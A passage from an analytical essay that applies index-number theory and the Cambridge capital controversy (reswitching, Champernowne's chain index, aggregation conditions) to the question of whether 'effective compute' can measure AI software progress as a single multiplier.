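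O'Donnell shows that drift can be large even with two goods. In his example, firm D uses three times firm A's inputs to make three units of each good, so its productivity should equal A's. But a Fisher index chained through two other firms gives D 1.74 times A's productivity. The drift is smaller in the American consumption data, where the chained Fisher index gives 1.81 and the direct comparison gives 1.87.

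The economist Charles Hulten set out in 1973 the conditions under which a chain of very small steps doesn't depend on the route. The quantities must combine into an aggregate that rises in proportion when they all do, and the prices that serve as weights must be proportional to the aggregate's partial derivatives. For effective compute the matching condition is easy to state. Each small step adds the growth in log C to the gain from better software, also in logarithms. The total is the same along every route only if the gain from a given software step doesn't depend on C. The score must then have the form

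S = G(A × C)

where A depends only on the method and G is one fixed curve. P fits this form and Q does not.

### The argument over proper indexes

Economists disagree about how much inconsistency is tolerable in an index. O'Donnell, who takes a strict view, calls an index proper if it satisfies six axioms. These include proportionality (if every quantity triples, the index must equal 3) and transitivity (the change from A to B times the change from B to C must equal the change from A to C). An index meets all six if it is a ratio Q(q₁)/Q(q₀), where Q is a single function that never falls when a quantity rises and doubles when all quantities double. The simplest way to build such an index is to use the same weights in every comparison.

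Fisher's index fails this standard. O'Donnell includes a firm C that makes the same outputs as firm B from the same inputs but faces different prices. Fisher's formula puts B's output at 2.92 times A's and C's at 2.00 times A's. O'Donnell concludes that the formula is unsuitable for comparing more than two cases. He answers the objection that constant weights are unrealistic over long periods by saying that no economic theory requires anyone to change weights from one comparison to the next. He is also unimpressed by superlative indexes, because a good approximation near one point doesn't guarantee consistency across many.

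Diewert accepts the axioms as reasonable but objects that they leave too much undecided. O'Donnell had earlier written that the choice of function is generally a matter of taste. Diewert imagines a prime minister who asks the chief statistician to change the weights so that inflation looks lower. If the choice were a matter of taste, the statistician would have little basis for refusing. The simplest proper indexes also make strong assumptions, since a fixed weighted sum treats all goods as perfect substitutes. When a new year's data arrive, the statistician must either keep the old weights or revise past figures. Diewert concludes that chained Fisher indexes remain useful, particularly when prices and quantities follow smooth trends.

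Effective compute with a fixed reference algorithm does well on one of O'Donnell's main tests. It assigns every model the compute the reference algorithm would need for the same score, so models with equal scores always get equal figures, and comparisons among any number of models are consistent. However, effective compute doesn't rise in proportion to physical compute. With Q, ten times as much physical compute raises effective compute about 32-fold. A chain avoids this by counting ten times the physical compute as a tenfold increase, but then the total depends on the route.

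O'Donnell can satisfy all his axioms for ordinary goods because he is free to choose the function. We lose that freedom when we require models with equal test scores to have equal effective compute. If effective compute must also rise in proportion to physical compute for every method, then one FLOP with Q must always be equivalent to the same number of FLOP with the old method, so Q's multiplier can't change with scale. No choice of weights or averaging formula avoids this. Forecasters who write E = A × C and expect equal values of E to mean equal capability are relying on both requirements.

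### When the old method can never get there

Price statisticians have a harder problem with goods that didn't exist in the base year. A smartphone's 2025 price, for example, has no 1975 price to be compared with. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1940 that statisticians use a reservation price for the missing year, one just high enough that nobody would have bought the good. Diewert thinks that estimating these prices for every missing product is hopeless with a price-based method, and that O'Donnell's focus on quantities makes the problem easier to handle.

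The multiplier has the same gap wherever the old method can't reach the new score with any amount of compute. Suppose the old method in the example stopped improving at a score of 16. At a score of 15, R would still be worth about 320×. At 18, which R reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP, there would be no finite multiplier. Hernandez and Brown said their method couldn't count this kind of progress.

In the 1880s, Julius Lehr and Alfred Marshall proposed chaining, one of the earliest answers to the new-goods problem, because neighbouring years have more goods in common than distant ones. Chaining would also produce a number for R. Q gives a 32× gain over the old method at a score of 15, which both can reach, and R gives a 10× gain over Q, so the chain gives 320× as before. But this figure no longer measures how much compute the old method would need to reach R's score, because no amount would be enough.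 Similarly, a chain of price comparisons tracks a new good's price after the good arrives but leaves out whatever people gained from its arrival.

Even a finite multiplier can be hard to interpret after a large change in methods. If each doubling of compute under a new approach raised capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today, progress that would require ten orders of magnitude more compute with today's methods would require about one with the new approach. A forecaster could describe the same progress as a huge or a modest increase in effective compute, depending on which methods are the base.

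### Reporting a multiplier

Reports should therefore state the base, scale and formula with every figure. "R is worth 1,000×" is too vague. A usable version is: "By direct comparison, the old method needs 1,000 times as much compute to match the score R reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP." Someone who reports 320× should add that it comes from chaining two comparisons at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain meets this standard because it is measured at AlexNet's accuracy and compares total operations directly. Their 7.5-million-fold increase does not, because its two factors come from different kinds of AI system. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold has a clear formula, but its main version holds the scaling exponents constant, which assumes that the base makes no difference. This assumption causes little error if real improvements resemble P, but if many resemble Q, a rate measured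 on small models will be too low for large ones.

Readers can compare two AI models without being misled if the base is stated. But a growth model's equations need a single figure, so its builder must choose between 320 and 1,000 before forecasting.

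## The Cambridge capital controversy and what it established

Statisticians take the weights for an index number from outside the index, usually from market prices. In the 1950s, Joan Robinson, Piero Sraffa and their colleagues at the University of Cambridge in England argued that this fails for capital, because the prices of capital goods depend on the rate of profit, which the theory using the measure has to explain. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the opposing side in a debate that lasted about twenty years.

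### Robinson's question

Robinson started with a complaint about teaching. Economics students learned to write

Q = f(L, K)

where Q is output, L is labour and K is capital. In an article of 1953 she complained that their teachers had them count labour in hours and then moved on, hoping they wouldn't ask "in what units K is measured".

Economists wanted this equation to predict output and to explain how income divides between wages and profits. Competing firms keep adding capital until the last unit just pays for itself, so the extra output from one more unit, called the marginal product of capital, should determine the rate of profit. More capital should then mean a lower marginal product and a lower rate of profit. Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, stress that causation here runs one way, from a physical quantity of capital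 to its price.

The reasoning works in an economy with a single good, such as corn that people can either eat or sow. Looms, ships and warehouses have no common physical unit, so economists add up their values instead. They can value a machine by what it cost to make or by what it will earn. Making a machine takes time, and so does earning money with it, so both methods need a rate of profit to compare sums from different dates. (In these models the rate of interest and the rate of profit are the same number.) If workers spend L_g units of labour on a machine t years before it is ready, and the wage is w, its value is

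K = w L_g (1 + r)^t

where r is the rate of profit. Robinson divided by the wage to get a measure in labour time, L_g(1 + r)^t, but r is still in it. Harcourt (1972), in *Search for a Will-O’-The-Wisp*, shows the effect with figures from David Champernowne. A machine that takes 29.84 units of labour two years in advance counts as 32.9 units of capital when the rate of profit is 5%, and as 36.1 when it is 10%. Physically it is the same machine.

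This circularity isn't a contradiction because, as Samuelson and others pointed out, simultaneous equations can determine the value of capital and the rate of profit together, as they do other prices. But if each depends on the other, the value of capital can't by itself explain the rate of profit, and economists have to prove, rather than assume, that more capital goes with a lower rate of profit.

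### When different machines can count as one input

Solow answered Robinson in 1955 by working out when the problem goes away. Suppose output depends on labour and two kinds of machine:

Q = F(L, K₁, K₂)

An economist would like to replace this with

Q = G(L, H(K₁, K₂))

where H is a single quantity of capital. This is possible only if the rate at which a firm can swap one machine for the other, while keeping output the same, doesn't depend on how much labour it employs. That rate is the ratio of the two marginal products, (∂F/∂K₁)/(∂F/∂K₂). Economists call the condition separability. Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, credits Wassily Leontief with the original theorem of this type, in 1947.

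Suppose two collections of machines are equally useful to ten workers. If they are also equally useful to a hundred, we can give them the same number and ignore what is in them; otherwise, no single number will do.

Take the function Q = L^0.6 × K₁^0.2 × K₂^0.2. The rate of substitution is K₂/K₁, which doesn't involve labour, so the two machines combine into one aggregate. Now suppose that the first machine needs operators and the second runs by itself:

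Q = √(L × K₁) + K₂

The rate of substitution is now ½√(L/K₁). With one unit of the first machine and 4 workers, a small increase in the first machine can replace an equal amount of the second. With 16 workers, it can replace twice as much. So we can't measure the firm's total capital without knowing how many workers it has.

Solow thought real economies would meet the condition only in "very special cases". Even when they do, the rate of profit doesn't drop out entirely. The marginal product of H is a rental, the amount a unit of capital earns in a year. The rental equals the rate of profit multiplied by the price of a unit of capital, and that price may change with the rate of profit.

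### Champernowne's chain

Champernowne accepted Robinson's logic but disliked a measure that counted identical machines as different amounts of capital. His solution, the chain index mentioned earlier, compares two techniques only at a rate of profit where they are equally profitable.

In his example, the first and second techniques are equally profitable at 20%, and their equipment is worth 20 and about 28 units of labour. The second and third are equally profitable at 10%, where the values are about 25 and 36. Champernowne linked the two comparisons through the second technique:

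20 : 28 : 28 × 36/25, or about 20 : 28 : 40

The third technique now counts as 40 at any rate of profit, so the revaluation is gone. The textbook theory also holds with this index. Between the second and third techniques, output is about 1.837L + 0.1661K. The coefficient 1.837 is both the marginal product of labour and the wage at which firms are indifferent between the two techniques. The coefficient 0.1661 is the 10% rate of profit multiplied by the price of a unit of indexed capital.

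Champernowne's index recorded capital consistently, but Harcourt points out that Champernowne had to know the rate of profit, or the wage, before he could build it. The index therefore could not be used to explain profits.

The chain also requires the techniques to be in a fixed order. As the rate of profit falls, firms must move from each technique to one with more capital and more output per worker, and they must never return to an abandoned technique. Champernowne found in an appendix that the index breaks down otherwise. If a technique is the cheapest at both high and low rates of profit, but not at rates in between, it needs two places in the chain.

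Robinson had another objection, which she considered more important. The chain compares economies that have each had the same rate of profit for a long time and in which everyone expects that rate to continue. Champernowne also hoped to use the chain to follow one economy as it accumulated capital. Robinson compared this to running a set of still photographs through a projector and taking the result for a film. An economy that moves from one rate of profit to another still has equipment chosen under the old one, and the move itself may change where the economy ends up.

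### A technique that comes back

Sraffa's book *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960) showed how serious the exception to Champernowne's ordering was. In this exception, which economists came to call reswitching, firms give up a technique as the rate of profit rises, then return to it as the rate rises further. Robinson had published a version of it in 1956, but few economists saw its importance at first.

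Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, illustrated reswitching with two ways of making champagne, using only labour, time and free grapes. Technique A needs 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique B needs 2 units three periods before and another 6 units one period before. With the wage set at 1, the costs are:

- A: 7(1 + r)²
- B: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

Setting the two costs equal, with x for 1 + r, and dividing both by x gives 7x = 2x² + 6, or (2x − 3)(x − 2) = 0. The solutions are x = 1.5 and x = 2, so the costs are equal at profit rates of 50% and 100%.

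| Rate of profit per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 8 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28 | 28 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

When the rate of profit is zero, only the total amount of labour matters, so A is cheaper because it uses less. At intermediate rates, B is cheaper because most of its labour comes late and ties up money for only one period. At very high rates, A is cheaper again because profit compounds for three periods on the 2 units of labour that B uses at the start.

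Rates of 50% and 100% would be very high for a single year, but a period can be longer. If it lasts ten years, they correspond to about 4% and 7% a year. The example is also extreme in that B's cost advantage is never more than about 1%, so a firm that chose the wrong technique in the middle range would hardly notice.

The example also undermines the idea that a lower rate of profit goes with more capital. Suppose a producer finishes one unit of champagne each period and pays wages when the work is done. With A, there are always two batches in progress, one just started and one a period old, while B has three. To get capital per worker, we can value these batches with Samuelson's cost equations and divide by the number of workers, which is 7 for A and 8 for B.

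| Rate of profit | A: capital per 1,000 workers, in units of champagne | B: capital per 1,000 workers, in units of champagne |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 107 | 89 |
| 50% | 159 | 123 |
| 0% | 286 | not in use |

As the rate falls from slightly above 100% to below it, producers move from A to B, and capital per worker drops from 107 to 89. Producers use less capital even though it has become cheaper to use. Economists call this reverse capital deepening, or capital-reversing. When the rate falls past 50%, producers go back to A and capital per worker rises from 123 to 159, as the textbook theory predicts. Reverse capital deepening can occur without reswitching, so it is the more general problem for the theory.

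Between those two switches, producers use B throughout, with the same workers and the same batches, but the measured stock rises from 89 to 123 as the rate of profit falls. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had described this revaluation effect decades earlier. Economists now call it a price Wicksell effect, and they call a change caused by a switch of technique a real Wicksell effect.

Even the direction of the revaluation depends on the unit. As the rate of profit falls from 100% to zero, A's capital measured in champagne rises from 107 to 286, but measured in wages it falls from three periods' wages per worker to two. This is because the wage buys four times as much champagne at the lower rate. Anyone asking whether the stock has grown therefore needs to choose a unit first, even though nothing in it has physically changed.

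### The surrogate production function

In 1962, four years before *A Summing Up*, Samuelson tried to show that economists could treat many different machines as if they were one substance, which he called jelly. He meant his "surrogate production function" to give the same relation between wages and profits as a more realistic model with a different machine for each technique.

The argument is easiest to see with two industries, one making corn and one making machines. Producing a unit of corn takes l₀ workers and k₀ machines. Producing a machine takes l₁ workers and k₁ machines. Machines last forever, and competition ensures that the price of each good equals its costs, including profit on the machines used. The wage in corn is then

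w = (1 − k₁r) / (l₀ + r(k₀l₁ − k₁l₀))

Economists plot the wage each technique allows against the rate of profit and call the graph a wage curve. At each rate of profit, competition leads firms to adopt the technique with the highest wage. If the curves are bent, two of them can cross twice, so a technique that is best at low rates of profit can be overtaken at intermediate rates and become best again at high ones.

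Samuelson assumed that both industries use the same number of machines per worker. The bracket k₀l₁ − k₁l₀ is then zero and the wage curve is a straight line. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so reswitching is impossible. But the same assumption fixes the price of a machine at l₁/l₀ units of corn, whatever the rate of profit, so economists could count machines in corn. Cohen and Harcourt conclude that the assumption turned the model back into one with a single good, as Samuelson later realised.

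Trevor Swan, an Australian economist, had avoided the problem more directly in 1956 by imagining capital as a set of Meccano, a construction toy, that firms could take apart and rebuild at no cost. Harcourt remarks that this assumption answers Robinson's question by removing the need to ask it.

In 1965 David Levhari, a student of Samuelson's, published a mistaken proof that reswitching couldn't occur in an economy where every good is needed, directly or indirectly, to produce every other. If correct, it would have confined the problem to special cases like champagne. Luigi Pasinetti of Cambridge soon produced a counterexample, and others followed. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed several refutations in a symposium in November 1966.

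According to Brown, the symposium established that reswitching or similar reversals can occur with machines or raw materials, with one consumer good or many, and whether or not the economy meets Levhari's condition. Strict reswitching requires a limited list of separate techniques, but reverse capital deepening can also happen when firms can vary their methods smoothly. Samuelson accepted that the textbook claims "cannot be universally valid".

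Some of the older theory survived. Brown notes that a higher rate of profit still means a lower wage under very general conditions. The claims that do not hold in general are those that need a quantity of capital, such as the claim that capital per worker falls as the rate of profit rises.

### Why a bad aggregate can fit the data

After 1966 economists could still defend the aggregate on the grounds that it worked. Fitted to national statistics, functions such as

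Q = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

often reproduced the data closely. This is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which A stands for the level of technology and a is the percentage by which output rises when labour grows by 1%.

Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, examined the conditions under which such a function exists. He assumed that each firm has its own kind of capital and that labour moves to wherever it produces most. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, he found that firms' production functions must be identical apart from a constant that converts one firm's capital into another's. One firm's machines may be twice as good as another's, but they must be twice as good in every situation, including with any number of workers. Combining several kinds of labour into one quantity also requires all firms to employ them in the same proportions, so a bakery would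 need the same mix of skills as a shipyard. Hardly any real economy comes close to meeting these conditions.

In 1971 Fisher tested how much this matters. He simulated economies whose firms had different Cobb-Douglas functions, so that no true aggregate existed. He then fitted an aggregate function to the totals, as an economist with only national data would. It often fitted the totals and predicted wages well. The fits were good when labour's share of income happened to stay roughly constant. Fisher concluded that the constant share made the Cobb-Douglas function fit, whereas many economists had taken the constant share to be a consequence of a Cobb-Douglas economy.

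Anwar Shaikh gave an algebraic reason in 1974. National accounts divide the value of output V into wages and profits, so by definition

V = wL + rK

Let a be labour's share of income. Then V = wL/a and also V = rK/(1 − a). Raising the first expression to the power a, raising the second to the power 1 − a, and multiplying them gives

V = B × L^a × K^(1−a), where B = (w/a)^a × (r/(1 − a))^(1−a)

If labour's share is constant, this is a Cobb-Douglas function. It follows from bookkeeping, without any assumption about how firms produce things. To show this, Shaikh invented an economy whose data spelled HUMBUG on a graph of output per worker against capital per worker. Using Solow's 1957 procedure, he fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to the data almost perfectly.

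Solow objected that this procedure wasn't a fair test because it calculates technical progress from whatever labour and capital leave unexplained. When he fitted the HUMBUG data by an ordinary regression with steady technical progress, the fit was very poor, so he was right that an aggregate function can fail to fit. But the form of B implies that a regression with a smooth trend will fit whenever the wage and the rate of profit make B grow smoothly, whether or not the aggregate exists.

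Jesus Felipe and John McCombie developed this criticism in a series of papers and a 2013 book. They argue that the problem comes from using values where the theory requires physical quantities. In their simulations, they knew how much each input contributed to physical output, but regressions on the value data returned the shares of income instead. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an aggregate is valid, and the estimated coefficients may describe how income is divided rather than how production works.

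### What the defenders kept

Most economists kept using aggregate capital, for reasons that the critics sometimes gave too little attention. Backhouse (2014) notes that Harcourt's book, the classic account of the dispute, is written from the English side's perspective. Harcourt also co-wrote the 2003 retrospective.

Solow used aggregate capital to estimate roughly such things as the contribution of new technology to growth, and never claimed that it was rigorous. He treated the data as if a simple model had produced them. For that purpose, an aggregate needs only to be approximately right. Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, mocked the critics for behaving as if someone who finds that a car needs five tyres must give up cars and travel by aeroplane.

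Sraffa thought this missed the point. He argued that statisticians can use an approximate measure, but a theoretical measure has to be exact, because a contradiction in the definition of capital is a defect in the theory that depends on it. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different uses of K. An approximation may be good enough to describe growth over a few decades, but it is less useful for explaining why profits exist or who should receive them. Those questions were much of the reason the debate was heated.

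Evidence that aggregates can fit the data without being valid is still a problem for Solow's defence. So is the poor performance of some of the simple model's predictions. Cohen and Harcourt note that the model predicts lower rates of return and slower growth in countries with more capital per worker, but these countries have neither.

A more rigorous defence does without aggregate capital. In general equilibrium models, each type of machine has its own quantity, price and marginal product, and a system of equations determines them all simultaneously. Christopher Bliss and Frank Hahn used these models to show that the idea of marginal products is consistent even when the idea of capital as a single quantity isn't. The critics' results don't refute this kind of theory.

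General equilibrium theory predicts less, however. Bliss found nothing in the theory to support the claim that an input will be cheaper in an economy that has more of it. Its equations may also have several solutions, and economists have no general proof that an economy that starts away from equilibrium will reach one. The critics have tried to extend their objection to this theory, and *Reswitching as a Cause of Instability of Intertemporal Equilibrium* links reswitching to instability in its models.

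The third defence is the empirical one that reversals, though possible, may be too rare to worry about. Han and Schefold (2006), in *An empirical investigation of paradoxes*, tested this with 32 OECD input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. For each of the 496 possible pairs of tables, they worked out which methods would be the most profitable at each rate of profit. They found one case of reswitching. Reverse capital deepening, or a similar reversal in the use of labour, appeared in about 3.65% of the cases they tested.

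This is the defenders' best evidence, and it is notable that Schefold works in Sraffa's tradition, which is the critics' own. Kersting and Schefold (2021) add that theory also predicts few reversals in economies with many industries. A likely reason is that wage curves calculated from real input-output tables tend to be nearly straight. If so, Samuelson's 1962 assumption of straight wage curves was wrong in principle but close to the facts, and revaluation effects should often be modest too.

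The evidence is limited because an input-output table combines thousands of products into a few dozen industries and already measures them in money, so it could hide reversals that more detailed data would reveal. Petri (2025), in *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, is still not convinced that reswitching is rare. He also argues that the theory would fail even if reswitching were rare, because economists still can't say what quantity of capital an economy starts with, and they need that quantity to derive the economy's demand for labour.

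The frequency of reversals seems irrelevant to this last point. If reversals are rare, it is safer to predict that a lower rate of profit will go with more capital per worker, but that doesn't make the quantity of capital independent of the rate of profit. Outside Samuelson's special case, the same equipment still changes value when that rate changes.

Brown advised testing each aggregate before using it, by checking the conditions for aggregation against data on the separate inputs. He thought this was feasible for labour and output but expected it to be very costly for capital, since someone would have to record the individual machines.

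## The capital objection applied to effective compute

Economists have used capital theory to study AI as a business asset, but apparently nobody has used it to examine effective compute. The strength of this new argument depends on how closely effective compute resembles aggregate capital.

### Matching the terms

In 1955, Solow asked under what conditions an economist can represent two kinds of machine with one quantity of capital. If we replace labour with training compute, machines with software techniques and output with a test score, the question becomes under what conditions a forecaster can represent a network design, an optimiser and a data filter with one multiplier.

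| Capital theory | Effective compute |
|---|---|
| Looms, ships and warehouses | Network designs, optimisers and data filters |
| Labour | Physical training compute |
| Output | Performance on a test |
| The quantity of capital, K | The multiplier, A |
| The rate of profit, which changes the value of a machine | The scale of compute, which can change the multiplier of a technique |
| Reswitching | Two techniques changing rank as compute grows |

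Compute has two roles in the right-hand column. It is the input used with the techniques, as labour is used with machines, and it also sets the conditions under which we value them, as the rate of profit does for capital. In economics, Solow's objection about separability concerned labour, while Robinson's objection about valuation concerned the rate of profit. For software, both objections reduce to whether the value of a technique depends on the amount of compute.

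The last row is the loosest match. Reswitching requires firms to return to a technique they had abandoned, but for software a single change of rank is enough to create a problem for A. K measures how much capital a technique uses, and using more isn't always better, but A is supposed to measure how good the software is. If P beats Q with 10²² FLOP but loses to it with 10²⁴, no single value of A for each can rank them correctly at both scales.

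This may happen with real techniques. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering the training text helps when compute is small, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

### Three conditions for one number

Let performance be

S = F(C, x)

where C is training compute and x is a bundle of techniques, meaning a particular design, optimiser, dataset and so on. More compute always gives a higher score.

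The weakest condition is that bundles rank the same at every scale. If x scores higher than y with 10²⁰ FLOP, it must also do so with 10²⁶, and bundles that tie at one scale must tie at all of them. A forecaster can then give each bundle a number h(x), higher for better bundles, and write

S = G(C, h(x))

This is Solow's separability condition with compute in place of labour. But h only ranks software. A forecaster can use it to say that 2026 software is better than 2020 software, but not how much better, so there would be no point in multiplying h by an amount of compute.

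To get a size, we can choose a reference bundle x₀ and look for the number m that satisfies

F(C, x) = F(m × C, x₀)

This m is the compute multiplier, and in general it depends on C. The second condition is that it doesn't. We can then call it A(x), and if g(z) is the score of the reference bundle with compute z,

S = g(A(x) × C)

Effective compute assumes this form. Because g increases with compute, the bundle with the larger A scores higher at every scale, so the second condition implies the first.

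One method can beat another at every scale without being worth a fixed multiple of compute. In the made-up test used earlier, the old method scored 2(log₁₀ C − 18) and R scored 3(log₁₀ C − 18). R scores higher at every scale above 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the old method needs 100 times as much compute to match R at 10²² FLOP and 1,000 times as much at 10²⁴.

The third condition concerns the parts of the bundle. It requires that

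A(x) = a₁(x₁) × a₂(x₂) × …

with one factor for each technique. This is a separate requirement. Two techniques might be worth 2× and 3× alone but only 4× together, and if those figures were the same at every scale, effective compute would be perfectly well defined. Nobody could work it out by multiplying the parts, though. It is also possible for gains to multiply at each amount of compute while changing from one amount to the next.

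The number of conditions required depends on the calculation. Hernandez and Brown needed none of the three for their 44-fold gain, which they measured at a single score. The 2024 statistical fit by Ho and colleagues needs the second but not the third, since it estimates a total without listing the parts. Multiplying separately measured improvements and then applying the product at another scale requires all three.

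Trevor Swan's Meccano was capital that firms could take apart and rebuild at no cost. This is unrealistic for looms but close to the truth for training methods, because a laboratory can choose its techniques afresh for each run, although it can't rebuild a finished model so easily. A laboratory that discovers Q can still use P, so the best score it can get from everything it knows can't fall at any scale. Its full set of techniques in 2026 therefore ranks at least as high as its set in 2020, even if individual techniques change rank.

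This mostly meets the first condition when we follow one laboratory over time, but it doesn't help with the second. If a laboratory already has P, learning Q gives no gain below 10²³ FLOP and a 3.2× gain at 10²⁴ FLOP. Two laboratories with different secrets can also change rank.

### Software that grows without an invention

Suppose a laboratory uses R throughout and raises its training budget from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. R's multiplier over the old method rises from 100 to 1,000. Physical compute has grown 100-fold and effective compute 1,000-fold, so the measured stock of software has grown tenfold, although nobody has invented anything. This is a revaluation effect, like the one in Samuelson's champagne example.

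Gundlach and colleagues projected the same effect for real designs. They considered a series of transformers trained with more compute each year, all using mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. The models' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every piece of text.

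The zero is doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues took the constant 2× from other people's work. Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. The 63% is an extrapolation from much smaller models. Still, the example shows how a forecaster could report rapid software progress for a series of models that all use the same techniques.

Forethought gives figures that can be used to estimate how much of past progress might be revaluation. They come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and the current version has revised some of the underlying estimates. As developers' training budgets grew between 2017 and 2025, software became 21,400 times more efficient. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same techniques made it 155 times more efficient. These gains are 4.3 and 2.2 orders of magnitude, so about half of the measured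 growth came from using existing techniques at a larger scale. The share would be different at another fixed scale.

Statistical estimates that rely on models' dates can easily miss this, because gains that came with more compute also came with later dates. The compute used for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, and the comparison makes the usual story of many small inventions hard to believe. At a rate of 10× a year, software should have become about a million times more efficient in between, yet the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. The post suggests two explanations, revaluation and better data. It also notes that AI had kept improving over the previous year without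 much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than revaluation does.

The comparison with capital is imperfect because the revaluation of R reflects a real gain. When the rate of profit falls, the half-finished champagne doesn't physically change. But when R's multiplier rises to 1,000, R matches a model that would take the old method 1,000 times as much compute, and effective compute describes that model correctly. However, a growth model that treats every rise in A as the product of research wrongly attributes the extra factor of ten to researchers.

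Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example. With C again standing for compute, suppose that

performance = min(A, C) × C

Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to use them. If algorithms are ahead of hardware, so that A is larger than C, performance is C². A researcher who estimates software quality by dividing performance by compute gets C. Measured software quality therefore grows exactly as fast as compute, even though the true A may not be changing.

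In defense of software progress, the same paper suggests that developers may have found techniques that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If their budgets had stayed fixed, they would have had more reason to look for techniques that improve small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The 155× figure therefore measures what the techniques people found are worth at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but not what they would have found if they had been limited to that much compute.

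### Why a close fit proves little

Economists estimate technical progress as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. They call this remainder total factor productivity, or the Solow residual. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the improvement in performance that growth in training compute doesn't explain.

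The trouble comes when someone offers a close relation between effective compute and performance as evidence that effective compute is a good measure. Let g⁻¹(S) be the compute the reference method needs to reach score S. Then

A = g⁻¹(S) / C, so E = A × C = g⁻¹(S)

Physical compute cancels out, so effective compute is just the score converted to FLOP using the reference curve. If we plot scores against effective compute, every point therefore falls exactly on that curve whatever the data, even if the data came from Shaikh's HUMBUG economy.

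The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how complete the cancellation is. Ho, Denain and colleagues define software quality as what remains of a model's capability score after subtracting k times the logarithm of its compute. If we add the two back together to get effective compute, its logarithm is the capability score divided by k. GPT-4 has a score of 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high setting, has 2.65. With the average k of 0.168, the ratio of their effective compute is

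e^((2.65 − 1.60)/0.168) ≈ 520

This calculation doesn't use either model's training compute, but it depends on k. With k = 0.12, the value from the LLaMA 3.1 family, the ratio would be about 6,300.

A good fit is more informative when the equation lets software quality vary less. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that software quality improves steadily with the date and is the same for everyone, so their equation could have failed, as Solow's regression failed on Shaikh's data. But Franklin Fisher's simulations showed that an aggregate can fit well where no true aggregate exists, and the same can happen with effective compute. R's multiplier over the old method is proportional to the square root of compute. If training budgets grow fourfold a year, the multiplier doubles every year, as it would if researchers found scale-invariant improvements at a steady pace. An equation that assumes steady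 improvement will therefore fit perfectly until budgets stop growing at that rate.

The best defence of an aggregate is that it predicts data not used to estimate it. Ho, Denain and colleagues have some evidence of this from comparing their capability scores with time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They estimated the relationship using about 60% of the models and kept the rest for checking. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

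They also found that a straight line through the scores up to September 2024 would have predicted slightly lower scores for the following year than the actual ones. This is probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, spread quickly after that date.

These are respectable results for a very simple measure, but they support the capability score, which Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated without using training compute. They don't show that software and compute combine into one quantity. A suitable test would take two models with equal effective compute on one set of benchmarks and compare them on a benchmark left out of the estimate. One model would have reached that level mainly through more FLOP, and the other mainly through better software. Another test would measure a multiplier on small runs and use it to predict the score of a much larger run in advance.

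### Where the comparison fails

Robinson's deeper complaint was that economists needed the rate of profit to measure the capital that was supposed to explain that rate. The definition of effective compute is not circular in this way, because it uses neither prices nor a rate of profit. Researchers can count FLOP without knowing the multiplier, and once they have stated the amount of compute, the test and the reference algorithm, the multiplier has a definite value. A multiplier reported without its scale is incomplete but not contradictory. The circularity in the previous argument is a weakness in one kind of evidence, and better evidence can fix it.

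Effective compute also isn't used to explain incomes, such as the salaries of AI researchers or the profits of chip makers. Sraffa's demand that a theoretical measure be exact therefore matters less for a forecaster who only wants to describe the last ten years than for a growth model in which research raises A and A in turn speeds up research, because A is part of that model's explanation.

Some economists study AI capital with prices and income shares, but this is a different aggregate from effective compute. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a combination of software, data and computing equipment that firms own or rent, and proposes tracking its rental price and its share of income. A fall in the price of using a model would matter a great deal to this measure but would not change the model's effective compute. The Cambridge objections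 to aggregate capital apply to this measure directly rather than by analogy.

### Separate series and what they cost

Critics of a single number can propose replacing the multiplier with a function or keeping several separate series. Gundlach and colleagues define a function f(C) that gives the multiplier of one algorithm over another at each amount of compute, and treat the usual multiplier as its value at one point. They also argue that progress is easier to understand along several axes, including efficiency, stability, capability and deployment cost.

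Statisticians describe the second choice as one between a dashboard and a composite index. *Composite indices* (Heys, 2024) reviews British experience with measures of health, wellbeing and public services, and concludes that a composite is worth having when its weights reflect what society values. Effective compute has clear weights, since each technique counts for the FLOP it saves at a given score, but the score itself may not have clear weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues admit that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, although the questions and answers would be the same. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found two main dimensions of ability. One resembled their general score, and the other separated models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

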